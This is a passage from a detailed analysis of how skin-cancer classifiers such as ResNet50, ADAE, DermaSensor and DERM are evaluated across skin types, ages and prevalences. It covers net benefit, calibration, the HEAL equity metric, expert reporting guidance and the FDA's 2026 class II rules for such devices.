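The lesions that ResNet50 called benign give the same differences. On darker skin, it spared 23 benign lesions from biopsy and missed 4 cancers. At four needless biopsies to one missed cancer, the 23 spared biopsies offset 5.75 missed cancers, a net gain of 1.75 cancers. On lighter skin, it spared 20 benign lesions, which offset 5 missed cancers, but it missed 9, a net loss of 4. ResNet50 therefore helps patients with darker skin and harms those with lighter skin, even though its precision was far better on lighter skin.

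The answer changes with the number of false alarms that equal one missed cancer:

| False alarms equal to one missed cancer | Gain per 100 lesions, lighter skin | Gain per 100 lesions, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.9 | +12.9 |
| 4 | −3.7 | +3.0 |
| 10 | −6.5 | −2.9 |

Gains are measured in cancers and compared with referring everyone. ResNet50 helps one group and harms the other only if a missed cancer is considered as bad as 2.2 to 5.75 false alarms. If it is considered as bad as ten, a clinic with these patients would do better to refer everyone than to use ResNet50.

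The exchange rate between false alarms and missed cancers need not be the same for both groups. Van Calster and colleagues say it may vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. On darker skin, the risk of keloids is a reason to count false alarms more heavily, but late diagnosis is a reason to count missed cancers more heavily. The choice of rate can change the result for darker skin, where ResNet50 gains 12.9 cancers per 100 lesions at two false alarms per missed cancer but loses 1.9 at eight.

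The reversal comes from prevalence, just as most of the precision gap did. Referring everyone is hard to beat when 74% of lesions are cancers, because there are few benign lesions to spare and many cancers to miss. For a prevalence p, the gain over referring everyone is

gain per lesion = t / (1 − t) × specificity × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p

If 33% of lesions were cancers in both groups, ResNet50 would gain 8.3 cancers per 100 lesions on lighter skin and 3.0 on darker skin. If 74% were cancers in both, it would lose 3.7 on lighter skin and 11.7 on darker skin. ResNet50 does better on lighter skin at any shared prevalence and exchange rate, because its sensitivity and specificity were both higher there.

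Comparing net benefit directly, without subtracting the value of referring everyone, has a similar problem. The maximum net benefit equals the prevalence, so even a perfect classifier would score 0.74 on lighter skin and 0.33 on darker skin. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) treats lower net benefit in groups with lower prevalence as expected. Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence, which gives ResNet50 0.86 on lighter skin and 0.58 on darker skin. According to Van Calster and colleagues, decision scientists object that a classifier's usefulness depends partly on prevalence.

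In an ordinary clinic, where perhaps 2% of lesions are cancers, few doctors would refer every lesion, so a classifier should be compared with referring no one. It is better than referring no one only if its precision is higher than t. At 2% prevalence, ResNet50 would raise about 16 false alarms for each cancer found on lighter skin and 25 on darker skin. If doctors would accept 20 false alarms per cancer found, ResNet50 would be worth using on lighter skin but not on darker skin. Precision can therefore change the decision when cancers are rare, even though it did not in the Bogotá sample.

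The Bogotá sample is too small to settle whether ResNet50 helped or harmed either group. Two more missed cancers on darker skin would have turned the gain at four to one into a loss. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from a loss of 5 cancers per 100 lesions to a gain of 11 for darker skin, and from a loss of 10 to a gain of 2 for lighter skin. Researchers disagree about whether to report such intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues generally advise reporting confidence intervals but make an exception for net benefit.

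### Calibrated risk

A classifier could also report the risk of cancer, so that each patient and doctor can choose their own threshold for a biopsy. A patient prone to keloids might want one only above 20%, while a patient who fears melanoma more than scars might choose 3%. This works only if the reported risks are calibrated in every group.

Calibration within a group also protects that group from the kind of loss that lighter-skinned patients had in Bogotá. If scores are calibrated, fewer than 20% of the lesions scoring below 20% are cancers, and at least 20% of the rest are. A doctor whose threshold for referral is 20% can clear the lesions that score below it and refer the rest, and on average will do no worse than by referring everyone or no one. This holds at any prevalence if the scores are calibrated for it.

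On lighter skin, 31% of the lesions ResNet50 classified as benign were cancers, so its threshold didn't correspond to a 20% risk. The researchers had used oversampling and class weights to make up for the uneven numbers of malignant and benign training images. These methods can help a network learn, but its scores then no longer estimate real risk unless someone corrects them. A lower threshold might have worked better in Bogotá, but the published results don't include the scores needed to check.

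Calibration alone doesn't determine whether a model is useful. A program that gave every lighter-skinned patient in Bogotá a risk of 74% and every darker-skinned patient 33% would be calibrated in both groups, but it couldn't distinguish moles from melanomas within either group. A poorly calibrated model can still be useful. When Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian model on 894 later patients, there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. At every threshold from 5% to 40%, its net benefit was still higher than that of treating everyone or no one.

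### Calibration by age, sex and skin type

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, compared the three best entries from ISIC's 2020 competition, including the winner, ADAE, with a simple baseline network, a ResNet-18 that they had trained on the competition's images. One test set, ISIC 2020, had 10,982 dermoscopic images from six centres, including 261 of melanomas. The other, PROVE-AI, had 603 images, including 95 of melanomas, that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had collected prospectively. The researchers did not retrain any of the programs for PROVE-AI.

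| Program | AUC-ROC, ISIC 2020 | AUC-ROC, PROVE-AI | Specificity, ISIC 2020 | Specificity, PROVE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE (first place) | 0.949 | 0.850 | 71% | 40% |
| Second place | 0.949 | 0.819 | 77% | 26% |
| Third place | 0.953 | 0.704 | 79% | 10% |
| Baseline | 0.866 | 0.735 | 45% | 12% |

The specificities are measured at thresholds that catch about 95% of the melanomas in each dataset. The third-place entry had the highest AUC-ROC on ISIC 2020 and the lowest on PROVE-AI, which Dominique and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

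The researchers then tested the calibration of ADAE and two of the networks it combines. They trained a second set of models to predict where ADAE's risk estimates were wrong, using the patient's age and sex, the body site, the hospital and, for PROVE-AI, skin type. For the lesions where those models predicted errors, they added up the differences between the actual outcomes and ADAE's estimates. A total larger than chance would produce indicates that ADAE is miscalibrated for at least one group of patients. To find out which characteristics mattered, the researchers took each one in turn, shuffled its values among patients and measured how much the total fell.

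ADAE failed on both datasets, overestimating risk for some patients and underestimating it for others. On ISIC 2020, the test statistic was 127.3 for overestimation and 8.5 for underestimation. On PROVE-AI, the statistics were 9.3 and 9.5. The 2020 training set had too few melanomas, so ADAE's developers added images from earlier competitions, which may have pushed its risk estimates up.

Apart from the risk estimate, age was the most important characteristic in all four tests of ADAE. Skin type was not a strong factor, but PROVE-AI had only 22 images of type IV skin and no results for types V or VI, so this finding can't be extended to patients with the darkest skin. One of the two component networks used patient data such as age. Age was a strong factor in that network's overestimates on PROVE-AI, but not on ISIC 2020. Two networks are too few to show whether adding a patient's age improves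 calibration.

Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance in their calibration test at zero, so any deviation from perfect calibration counted as an error. Van Calster and colleagues warn that such tests can flag trivial errors in a large dataset and miss serious errors in a small one. They recommend plotting predicted against observed risk, with confidence intervals, and suggest separate plots by group as one way to assess fairness. Dominique and colleagues don't report how far ADAE's predicted risks were off at any age, so a doctor can't tell from the study whether a predicted risk of 15% for a 70-year-old should be 14% or 5%.

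The study's account of skin type is also inconsistent. According to the discussion, ADAE ranked lesions significantly worse on type I skin than on type II, for both sexes and both age groups. In the results table, ADAE did slightly better on type I in all four comparisons, and none of the differences was significant. A table also lists 16 melanomas among the 46 lesions on type I skin, but the sensitivities and specificities beside that count are consistent only with nine.

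The age groups in PROVE-AI are large enough for a rough calculation of net benefit. At the threshold in the table above, ADAE missed two of 63 melanomas in patients aged 65 or over and correctly cleared 57 of 233 benign lesions. In younger patients, it missed two of 32 melanomas and cleared 148 of 275 benign lesions. ADAE is therefore better than referring everyone or no one if a missed melanoma counts as much as about 2.9 to 28 false alarms in older patients, or 4.2 to 74 in younger ones. At four to one, it is better than both alternatives in older patients but slightly worse than referring no one in younger ones. Its specificity was about 30 points higher in younger patients, but it did worse by this measure because only 10% of their lesions were melanomas, compared with 21% in older patients. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the threshold on the same patients.

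### Better performance for the worse-off

Most fairness measures treat equal performance as the ideal. Researchers at Google have argued that a medical program should instead work better for groups with worse health. Their framework, HEAL, stands for Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe four steps:

1. Choose the patient groups and a measure of the program's performance.
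2. Measure how much worse some groups' health already is.
3. Measure the program's performance in each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that the program performs better where health is worse.

Finally, the researchers rank the groups by health and by performance, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. They repeat this on many random resamples of the test cases. The HEAL metric is the share of resamples in which the AI tends to perform better for groups with worse health.

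Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, applied the HEAL metric to a program that uses photographs and a short medical history to suggest diagnoses from among 288 skin conditions. They used 5,420 cases from US primary care and Australian skin cancer clinics, and counted the program as right if its top three suggestions included the diagnosis made by a panel of three dermatologists. Across all conditions, the metric was 80.5% for race and ethnicity, 92.1% for sex and 0.0% for age. For skin cancer alone, the age figure was 73.8%. Schaekermann and Horn explain that people aged 70 and over have the worst outcomes from skin conditions other than cancer, but the program didn't perform best for them.

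Schaekermann and Horn acknowledge that a developer can raise the HEAL metric by making a model worse. In their example, one model is right for 75% of a group with worse health and 70% of a group with better health. Another is also right for 75% of the first group, but for 80% of the second. The first model has the better HEAL metric, although it is no more accurate for the less healthy group and less accurate for the healthier one. They therefore recommend accepting a change to a model only if it leaves no group worse off.

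The metric also doesn't measure the size of any difference. With only two groups, such as men and women, the correlation between the rankings is always 1 or −1. The 92.1% for sex is therefore only the share of resamples in which the program did better, by any margin, for the sex with worse health.

The choice of health measure can determine which group is ranked worst off. Spitz and colleagues ranked racial and ethnic groups by years of life lost per 100,000 people. For melanoma alone, that measure would probably rank White Americans as worst off, because they get the disease far more often. Ranking by survival after diagnosis would put Black Americans in that position instead. Matos and colleagues also object that the outside data used to rank groups may be arbitrary. They advise caution with a version of HEAL based on sensitivity until researchers have validated it.

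HEAL doesn't settle which measure of accuracy to use either. If patients with darker skin have worse outcomes, ResNet50 fails in Bogotá when judged by sensitivity, which was lower for them, but passes when judged by negative predictive value, which was higher. Schaekermann and Horn add that the framework doesn't model cause and effect, so a good result doesn't show that a program would narrow any health gap.

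The ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu consider what to do when a program works worse for a group with few patients in its training data. Using it on that group can harm its members, but withholding it from everyone until it improves would lead to avoidable deaths in the groups it already works well for. Using melanoma as one of two case studies, they argue for selective deployment, which means using the program only for groups it works well enough for.

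Selective deployment, which means using a model only for groups in which it works well enough, could prevent deaths in the short run, but the people left out are often those whom health services already serve badly. Which groups are left out depends on how a clinic defines "well enough". If one missed cancer counts as much as four false alarms, net benefit in the Bogotá sample would favour using ResNet50 on darker skin and withholding it on lighter skin, which most advocates of selective deployment probably don't intend.

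### What expert guidance recommends

In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for medical prediction models. They recommend that every study report AUC-ROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease. Researchers may also report sensitivity together with specificity, or precision together with negative predictive value, as descriptive measures.

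The researchers object to measures such as accuracy mainly because a wrong model can score better than a correct one. Suppose a lesion has a 30% chance of being cancer and the biopsy threshold is 10%. A correct model would flag it. But such lesions are benign 70% of the time, so a model that wrongly put the risk at 5% and cleared it would usually score better on accuracy. When the researchers corrected the ovarian model's risk estimates, it scored markedly worse on most summary measures of this kind.

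Their second test is that a measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly weigh the harms of errors. Only the F1 score failed both tests, out of 32 measures. It combines precision and sensitivity and ignores benign lesions that a classifier correctly clears. Morales-Forero and colleagues reported a significant gap on F1, among other measures.

Matos and colleagues did the same for comparisons between groups. They found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one, net benefit by group, measured whether a model leads to better decisions. Their verdicts on the measures most relevant to skin cancer were:

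| Measure compared between groups | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | Recommended, together with a measure of calibration |
| Net benefit | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Calibration error | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Use with caution, and report both |
| Precision and negative predictive value | Use with caution, and report both |
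| AUC-PR | Inadvisable |
| Accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1 | Inadvisable |
| Equalised odds as a single number | Inadvisable |

Van Calster and Collins co-wrote both sets of recommendations, so the two are not independent. Matos and colleagues also concede that net benefit by group needs more testing. In one of their examples, a model of diabetes risk had a higher net benefit for Asian and Black people in Britain when it took ethnicity into account.

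They doubt that equality should be the aim, and prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group. If a clinic had required 90% sensitivity, ResNet50 would have failed in both Bogotá groups, at 89% and 79%. Closing the gap by missing more cancers on lighter skin would not have helped it pass.

Reporting guidelines are less specific. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations, which drew on input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. The recommendations say that developers should name the groups at risk of worse performance before testing, then report results for each group, with the uncertainty, and compare the groups with each other and with the overall result. Developers should also look for problems in groups they hadn't thought of, say whether thresholds differ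 between groups, and plan how to manage any risks they find. The recommendations don't prescribe a measure. They also don't endorse methods for equalising performance, because research on the validity of those methods is still under way.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, is similarly cautious. Matos and colleagues say that it and STANDING Together give few specifics about fairness, partly because fairness has no agreed definition. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies that compare an AI's calls with a reference diagnosis. It builds on STARD 2015, under which authors should publish the table of calls against diagnoses and give confidence intervals. With such a table for each group, readers can calculate net benefit at whatever exchange rate they think right.

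## What the US regulator requires for approval

A company that wants to sell a skin-cancer device to American doctors must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In March 2026 the FDA published its requirements for devices that help skin-cancer specialists judge suspicious lesions. Manufacturers have to show a sensitivity of at least 90% for the most dangerous lesions and analyse their results by age, body site and skin type. The 90% minimum applies to all patients together, so a device can reach it and still miss a much larger share of melanomas in one group than in another.

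### From class III to class II

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Manufacturers of class I devices, such as elastic bandages, must follow general rules, such as those on registration and record-keeping. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings on the label. To sell a class II device, a manufacturer usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new device must have the same purpose, and if its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the old one and raise no different questions about safety.

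Class III is the strictest class. A company that makes breast implants, for example, has to prove with its own data that they are safe and effective, describe how it manufactures them and report to the FDA every year. According to an FDA (2022) briefing paper, a device belongs in class III if the FDA lacks the information to write adequate special controls for it and the device either is important to health or may carry an unreasonable risk.

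Two skin-cancer devices were in class III. MelaFind, which the FDA approved in 2011, photographs a lesion in ten wavelengths of light. Nevisense, approved in 2017, passes a weak electric current through the lesion. Both catch nearly all melanomas but give many false alarms. In its main trial, MelaFind had a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 10.6%, compared with a specificity of 5.5% for the dermatologists. Nevisense had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 34.4%. MelaFind has since left the market because its low specificity led to unnecessary biopsies, according to Dermatology Times' *AI enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care*.

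The Federal Register order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, of 25 March 2026, moved both devices to class II, effective 24 April. The FDA expects the change to bring more such devices to market. It accepts that they may work from dermoscopic images, so a program like ADAE, the 2020 competition winner, could take this route if the FDA found it substantially equivalent. The order covers only prescription devices for doctors trained in skin cancer to use on lesions they already find suspicious. It doesn't cover screening, triage or consumer apps, and programs that keep learning while in use would probably not qualify.

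### The special controls

The controls that bear on accuracy are specific about some things and vague about others:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide | What the FDA left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | At least 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential, or a clinical justification for less | How precise the estimate must be |
| Specificity | A clinical justification for the reported figure | Any minimum |
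| Help to doctors | Proof that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it | Which measure of accuracy to use |
| Patient groups | Tests across age, body site, skin type and other relevant factors, with results analysed by group | Any minimum result, or number of cancers, per group |
| Labelling | Sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals, plus results for all clinically relevant groups | Which groups are clinically relevant |
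| After sale | Surveillance showing that the device performs as intended | Whether to require it, since the FDA can waive it |

Metastatic potential is a lesion's tendency to spread, and the FDA gives melanoma as its example. Limiting the 90% requirement to such lesions makes it harder to meet, because good results on the more common carcinomas can't make up for missed melanomas.

A device that flagged every lesion would meet the sensitivity requirement, and there is no minimum specificity to rule it out. The requirement that a device make doctors more accurate should exclude it, because a doctor learns nothing from a device that always gives the same answer. But if a manufacturer could choose sensitivity alone as the measure of accuracy, doctors who biopsied more lesions of every kind would count as more accurate.

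The FDA also wants dermatologists, or other typical users, to choose the test lesions. The manufacturer has to justify the number and range of "mimics", which are benign lesions that look like cancer. These rules should make the results more realistic, since a test full of obviously harmless moles would exaggerate specificity. But they don't ensure that these users choose lesions the same way for every patient group.

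Labels must also describe the patients whose data trained the program and name any groups for whom it may work less well or has not been validated. A doctor should therefore be able to learn from the label if the manufacturer of an FDA-authorized device tested it on very few people with dark skin.

### Whether the 90% applies to each group

The binding text is at the end of the order, in section 878.1820 of the federal regulations. Clause (b)(1)(iii)(A) sets the 90% requirement by type of lesion and doesn't mention patient groups. Clause (b)(1)(iii)(D) requires "subgroup analysis by relevant risk factors", including age, body site and skin type, but sets no level that any group must reach. The 90% minimum therefore applies to dangerous lesions overall, not to each patient group.

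A small group has little effect on the overall figure. In the German study of ADAE, only one of the 653 melanomas was on type V or VI skin, so overall sensitivity would have been 92% whether ADAE found it or missed it. A manufacturer using these data to report sensitivity for types V and VI would get either 0% or 100%, and either figure would be almost meaningless because it is based on one melanoma.

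FDA reviewers can still object to a poor result in one group. The manufacturer has to show that the device works as intended in the patients it is for, and the reviewers could ask for more data, a warning or a narrower intended use. But they would decide this separately for each application. The FDA didn't adopt the rule that Matos and colleagues recommend, which would set a minimum performance for every group.

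The requirement that doctors perform better with a device than without it also applies to the intended patients as a whole, so the device could improve doctors' decisions on light skin, worsen them slightly on dark skin and still pass.

A company may need a new application if it moves the decision threshold after approval to correct a gap between patient groups. The FDA lists a changed threshold among the modifications likely to require one, unless the company described the change in advance in a plan that the agency cleared.

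### The 2022 panel

The FDA first proposed the move to class II in June 2022 and put it to an advisory panel a month later. Its draft controls required only that sensitivity and specificity be "acceptable". The transcript, FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022), records no formal vote, but the chair asked each member whether the FDA had enough information to write adequate special controls. Only Katalin Roth, an internist, and Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist who specialises in imaging, agreed that it did, and Rotemberg had a long list of controls to add.

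Karla Ballman, a biostatistician at Cornell, objected that nobody had settled how much specificity a device could give up for more sensitivity. "I could come up with a more sensitive instrument that says biopsy everyone," she said. Before any move to class II, she wanted agreed performance standards under which gains in sensitivity reduced specificity little or not at all.

Steven Skates, a biostatistician at Massachusetts General Hospital, proposed a way to set such a standard from MelaFind's trial. He suggested the ratio

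melanomas found / (melanomas missed + needless biopsies / 700)

where 700 needless biopsies count as much as one missed melanoma. He offered the 700 as a figure that dermatologists could change. The trial's dermatologists found 173 melanomas, missed two and raised 1,375 false alarms, for a ratio of about 43. MelaFind missed three and raised about 1,300 false alarms, for a ratio of 35. Skates calculated that MelaFind would need a specificity of about 54% to match the dermatologists.

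Net benefit leads to almost the same conclusion. MelaFind spared 75 more benign lesions from biopsy than the dermatologists did but missed one more melanoma, so it did worse if a missed melanoma is as bad as more than 75 needless biopsies. Using Skates's figure of 700 needless biopsies per missed melanoma, MelaFind would have had to spare 700 more benign lesions than the dermatologists to match them, which would require a specificity of 54%. But the two differed by only one melanoma, so the trial can't show that dermatologists are better at finding melanomas.

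Skates also wanted to apply the target of 43 to other populations. That would be a mistake when comparing patient groups, because the ratio, like precision, depends on prevalence. If melanoma had been a tenth as common in the trial, the dermatologists would have had a ratio of about 8 with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Rotemberg praised Skates's analysis but said it left out what happens after the device misses a lesion. A doctor might biopsy the lesion anyway because it looks suspicious, or check it again in three months. Missing an invasive melanoma is also much worse than missing a severely abnormal mole. She and several others wanted prospective trials in which doctors used the device.

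Several members raised skin colour. Rotemberg wanted the FDA to list biased performance as a separate risk and to require results by skin tone, ethnicity, body site and type of melanoma. Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern University, wanted devices to miss few melanomas in every ethnic group and at every body site. Karen Burke, another dermatologist, said a fair trial would have to include everyone, but the existing devices can't be used on the palms and soles, where the most serious melanomas in Black patients often grow.

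### How the FDA replied

The FDA went ahead despite the panel's doubts. It argued that it could learn enough from MelaFind's application, published studies, and its own databases of recalls and harmful events. It added that the law allows it to write special controls from the evidence on a single device and doesn't require data from everyday use. It also counted in the devices' favour that they only advise a specialist who has already examined the lesion.

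The databases are the weakest part of this argument. Roth told the panel that ten years without reports of harm should ease its concerns. Alam answered that few doctors used the devices and that voluntary reporting catches very little. A similar database for skin procedures had received 15 reports in three years, although the society behind it had about 6,000 members. A missed melanoma seems especially unlikely to be reported, because the doctor may not learn of it for months and may not connect it with the device.

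In response to the panel, the FDA added the 90% minimum, the comparison of aided and unaided doctors, the tests across skin types and the surveillance after sale to the final rules. It declined to list bias as a separate risk, reasoning that missed cancers and false alarms already cover it. Those categories do cover each individual error, but an overall error rate doesn't show which patients are affected.

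More than 50 people and organisations commented on the proposal or the panel meeting. One recommendation was that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity should exceed 90%. This is much stricter than requiring an estimate of 90%, which a device could reach by finding 9 of 10 melanomas. To meet the stricter rule by the Wilson method, a device would need to find every melanoma in a sample of at least 35, or about 133 of 140. MelaFind and Nevisense would pass on their trial results, with lower ends of about 95% and 94%. But if the rule applied to each skin type separately, almost any device would fail because there would be too few melanomas on dark skin.

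The FDA's reply repeats the 90% requirement without discussing the confidence interval. Manufacturers have to "demonstrate" 90%, which reviewers could interpret as requiring statistical proof, but the order isn't explicit about this. The label must include confidence intervals, so doctors will at least see how uncertain the overall figures are.

Another commenter proposed requiring sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than one. Random flagging gives a sum of one, so a device would only have to do better than chance. MelaFind would pass with 1.09. In Bogotá, VGG16 would fail on darker skin with 0.95, but ResNet50 would pass with 1.38, despite missing a fifth of the cancers. The FDA didn't adopt the proposal, and its requirement to improve on unaided doctors is more demanding.

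Commenters also disagreed about darker skin, with some saying that devices should work on types IV to VI before sale and others preferring to phase in the evidence or rely on warnings. As a compromise, the FDA requires manufacturers to include the skin types of their intended patients in the tests, but lets them fill gaps in rarer groups with surveillance after sale. For these later studies, the agency generally expects a company to enrol its first patient within six months of agreeing a study plan, half of the patients within two years and all of them within three. Alam had told the panel he was sceptical of such studies because doctors would already be using the device.

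### DermaSensor

The FDA had already authorised DermaSensor in January 2024 to help primary care doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over to a dermatologist. The device shines white light into a lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. It falls under a separate class II rule, so the 90% clause for specialists' devices doesn't apply. But the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes, is unusually detailed and shows how the agency weighs such results.

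In the main trial, primary care doctors at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients, and every lesion was biopsied. The 224 lesions counted as positive included 19 severely abnormal moles, which are not cancer.

| | Positive call | Negative call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or severely abnormal mole | 214 | 10 | 224 |
| Benign | 1,074 | 281 | 1,355 |
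| Total | 1,288 | 291 | 1,579 |

Sensitivity was 95.5% and specificity 20.7%. Precision, calculated from the first column, was 16.6% (214 of 1,288). Of all the lesions, 14.2% were cancers or severely abnormal moles, so a positive call barely changed the odds. A negative call was more informative, because the share was only 3.4% among lesions called negative.

Compared with referring everyone, DermaSensor avoided referring 281 benign lesions but missed 10 positives, or about 28 avoided referrals for each missed positive. It raised about five false alarms for each positive it found. By net benefit, it is therefore better than referring everyone or no one if a missed cancer is as bad as roughly 5 to 28 false alarms.

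The doctors' judgement had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. DermaSensor found about 28 more positives than the doctors did and raised about 450 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra positive. The FDA accepted DermaSensor's low specificity because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much more dangerous than a false alarm, and because the doctor makes the final decision. It didn't say how many false alarms it would accept.

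DermaSensor also gives each positive lesion a score from 1 to 10. Of the lesions that scored 10, 61% were cancerous. Of those that scored 2, only 3.3% were, no higher than the rate after a negative result. A doctor who treated all positive results alike would lose most of the useful information.

Negative calls were also hard to reproduce. In a separate test on 64 lesions, agreement between repeated scans was only 46% for negative calls, compared with 95% for positive ones. The FDA considered this acceptable given the clinical results and required the information on the label.

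### Whether doctors did better with DermaSensor

In three further studies, primary care doctors judged pictures of lesions with and without DermaSensor's result. These studies show why it matters that the rule for specialists' devices does not define accuracy.

| Study | Sensitivity, without → with | Specificity, without → with | Balanced accuracy | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lesion types, 108 doctors | 82.0% → 91.4% | 44.2% → 32.4% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 0.708 → 0.762 |
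| Mostly pigmented lesions, 77 doctors | 80.5% → 86.3% | 45.7% → 35.1% | 63.1% → 60.7% | 0.702 → 0.717 |
| Suspected melanomas, 118 doctors | 73.7% → 81.8% | 44.2% → 38.6% | 59.0% → 60.2% | 0.630 → 0.671 |

The doctors' AUC-ROC improved in all three studies, but their balanced accuracy fell slightly in the first two. With the device's help, they ranked the lesions better but also referred more patients. If 14% of lesions were positive, as in the main trial, the doctors would have made about 4 to 11 extra needless referrals for each extra cancer found.

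In its own summary, DermaSensor emphasises that the share of cancers doctors missed fell by half in the first study, from 18.0% to 8.6%, but doesn't mention that specificity fell by 12 percentage points. It also gives the device's AUC-ROC in the main trial as 0.803, whereas the FDA gives 0.790.

### DermaSensor by age and cancer type

The main trial's results by age show how the choice of measure changes which group seems to be better served:

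| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 9 of 9 | 39 of 170 (23%) | 5% | 6% |
| 50–59 | 43 of 45 | 72 of 299 (24%) | 13% | 16% |
| 60–69 | 62 of 66 | 89 of 405 (22%) | 14% | 16% |
| 70–79 | 59 of 60 | 27 of 214 (13%) | 22% | 24% |
| 80–89 | 36 of 37 | 7 of 67 (10%) | 36% | 38% |

DermaSensor's specificity is about half as high after age 70, yet its precision is highest in the oldest patients because many more of their lesions are cancers. An auditor who looked only at precision would conclude that the device performs worst for people in their forties, even though its specificity is lowest for people in their eighties.

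Despite its overall sensitivity of 95.5%, DermaSensor was less sensitive to melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers. It found only 24 of 29 melanomas (83%, interval 64% to 94%), compared with 98% of basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. When severely abnormal moles are counted with the melanomas, it found 42 of 48 (87.5%). Either figure would have needed a clinical justification if the specialists' rule had applied to DermaSensor.

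Leaving out patients under 40 raises the combined figure to 37 of 41, or 90.2%. The device found only five of the seven melanomas and severely abnormal moles in those patients. Restricting its use to older patients spares younger ones a less reliable test, but it also shows that a manufacturer can reach 90% by changing which patients the device is intended for, without improving the device.

### DermaSensor by skin type

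CancerNetwork (2024) reports results by skin type from a 2023 conference. Sensitivity was 96% for types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI, and AUC-ROC was 0.779 and 0.764 respectively. The researchers described the variation as minimal. But types IV to VI had only 48 cancers, of which 44 were found, so the confidence interval for that group's sensitivity is 80% to 97%. The true sensitivity for darker skin could be anywhere from about 2 points higher than for lighter skin to 16 points lower.

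The group with skin types IV to VI also included very few people with dark brown or black skin. Of the 1,005 patients, 276 had types IV to VI, but only 29 were not White and only seven were Black. At least 247 of the 276 (89%) must therefore have been White people who tan easily, so the 92% is mostly a result for them. In the training data, only 11 of 1,067 patients were known to have type V or VI skin, although skin type was missing for about a third.

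For melanoma, including severely abnormal moles, DermaSensor found 32 of 36 lesions on skin types I to III and 10 of 12 on types IV to VI (confidence interval 55% to 95%). Primary care doctors had found 8 of the same 12, and the FDA took the difference as a sign of a "margin of safety". A difference of two lesions is very weak evidence for that, because chance could easily produce it even if the device found every lesion the doctors did.

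The FDA also concluded that DermaSensor helped doctors with patients aged 40 and over of all six skin types, but its own figures for melanoma don't support this. In the study of mostly pigmented lesions, patients in this age group had four melanomas on skin types IV and V and none on type VI. Doctors' average sensitivity on those four was about 65% without the device and 62% with it. Seventy-seven doctors looked at each lesion, but four melanomas are too few to show whether the device would raise or lower sensitivity on others.

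The label is more cautious. It warns that there are fewer data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and that the decision to refer these patients with suspicious pigmented lesions "should be primarily based on clinical concern". In effect, doctors should rely less on the device in the group where its accuracy is least certain. This is sensible, but it means these patients get less of whatever benefit the device offers.

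The label also excludes lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, because the company didn't test the device on them. Most melanomas in Black patients grow in these places, so a good result on other body sites would not show whether the device is useful for those melanomas.

The FDA required DermaSensor's maker to keep testing the device after it went on sale, in groups that represent the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. Such groups would still include few melanomas on dark skin, so the company would need to oversample those cases to measure sensitivity on dark skin.

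### The FDA's general guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance for AI in all kinds of medical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the draft as covering a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. The draft includes advice on transparency and bias. Unlike the special controls, FDA guidance is not legally binding, so even a final version couldn't impose a minimum sensitivity for each patient group.

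In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said it still planned to issue the final version of the general guidance, according to MedTech Dive. The guidance is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Until the FDA finishes the general guidance, the March 2026 order remains its most specific public statement on how manufacturers of skin-cancer devices for specialists should test and report results by patient group.

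## Monitoring group performance after deployment

Since 2020, some English hospitals have used DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a classifier that can discharge patients without a doctor looking at their lesions. Its London maker, Skin Analytics, has to keep checking that it works, as US manufacturers do under the FDA's rules on surveillance after sale. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that DERM, already used by 25 trusts, would go live that autumn in all 18 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in South East England, covering another 9 million people. The main published study included only two cancers on skin types V and VI, but monitoring across all these trusts could eventually show how well DERM finds cancer on dark skin.

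### How DERM discharges patients

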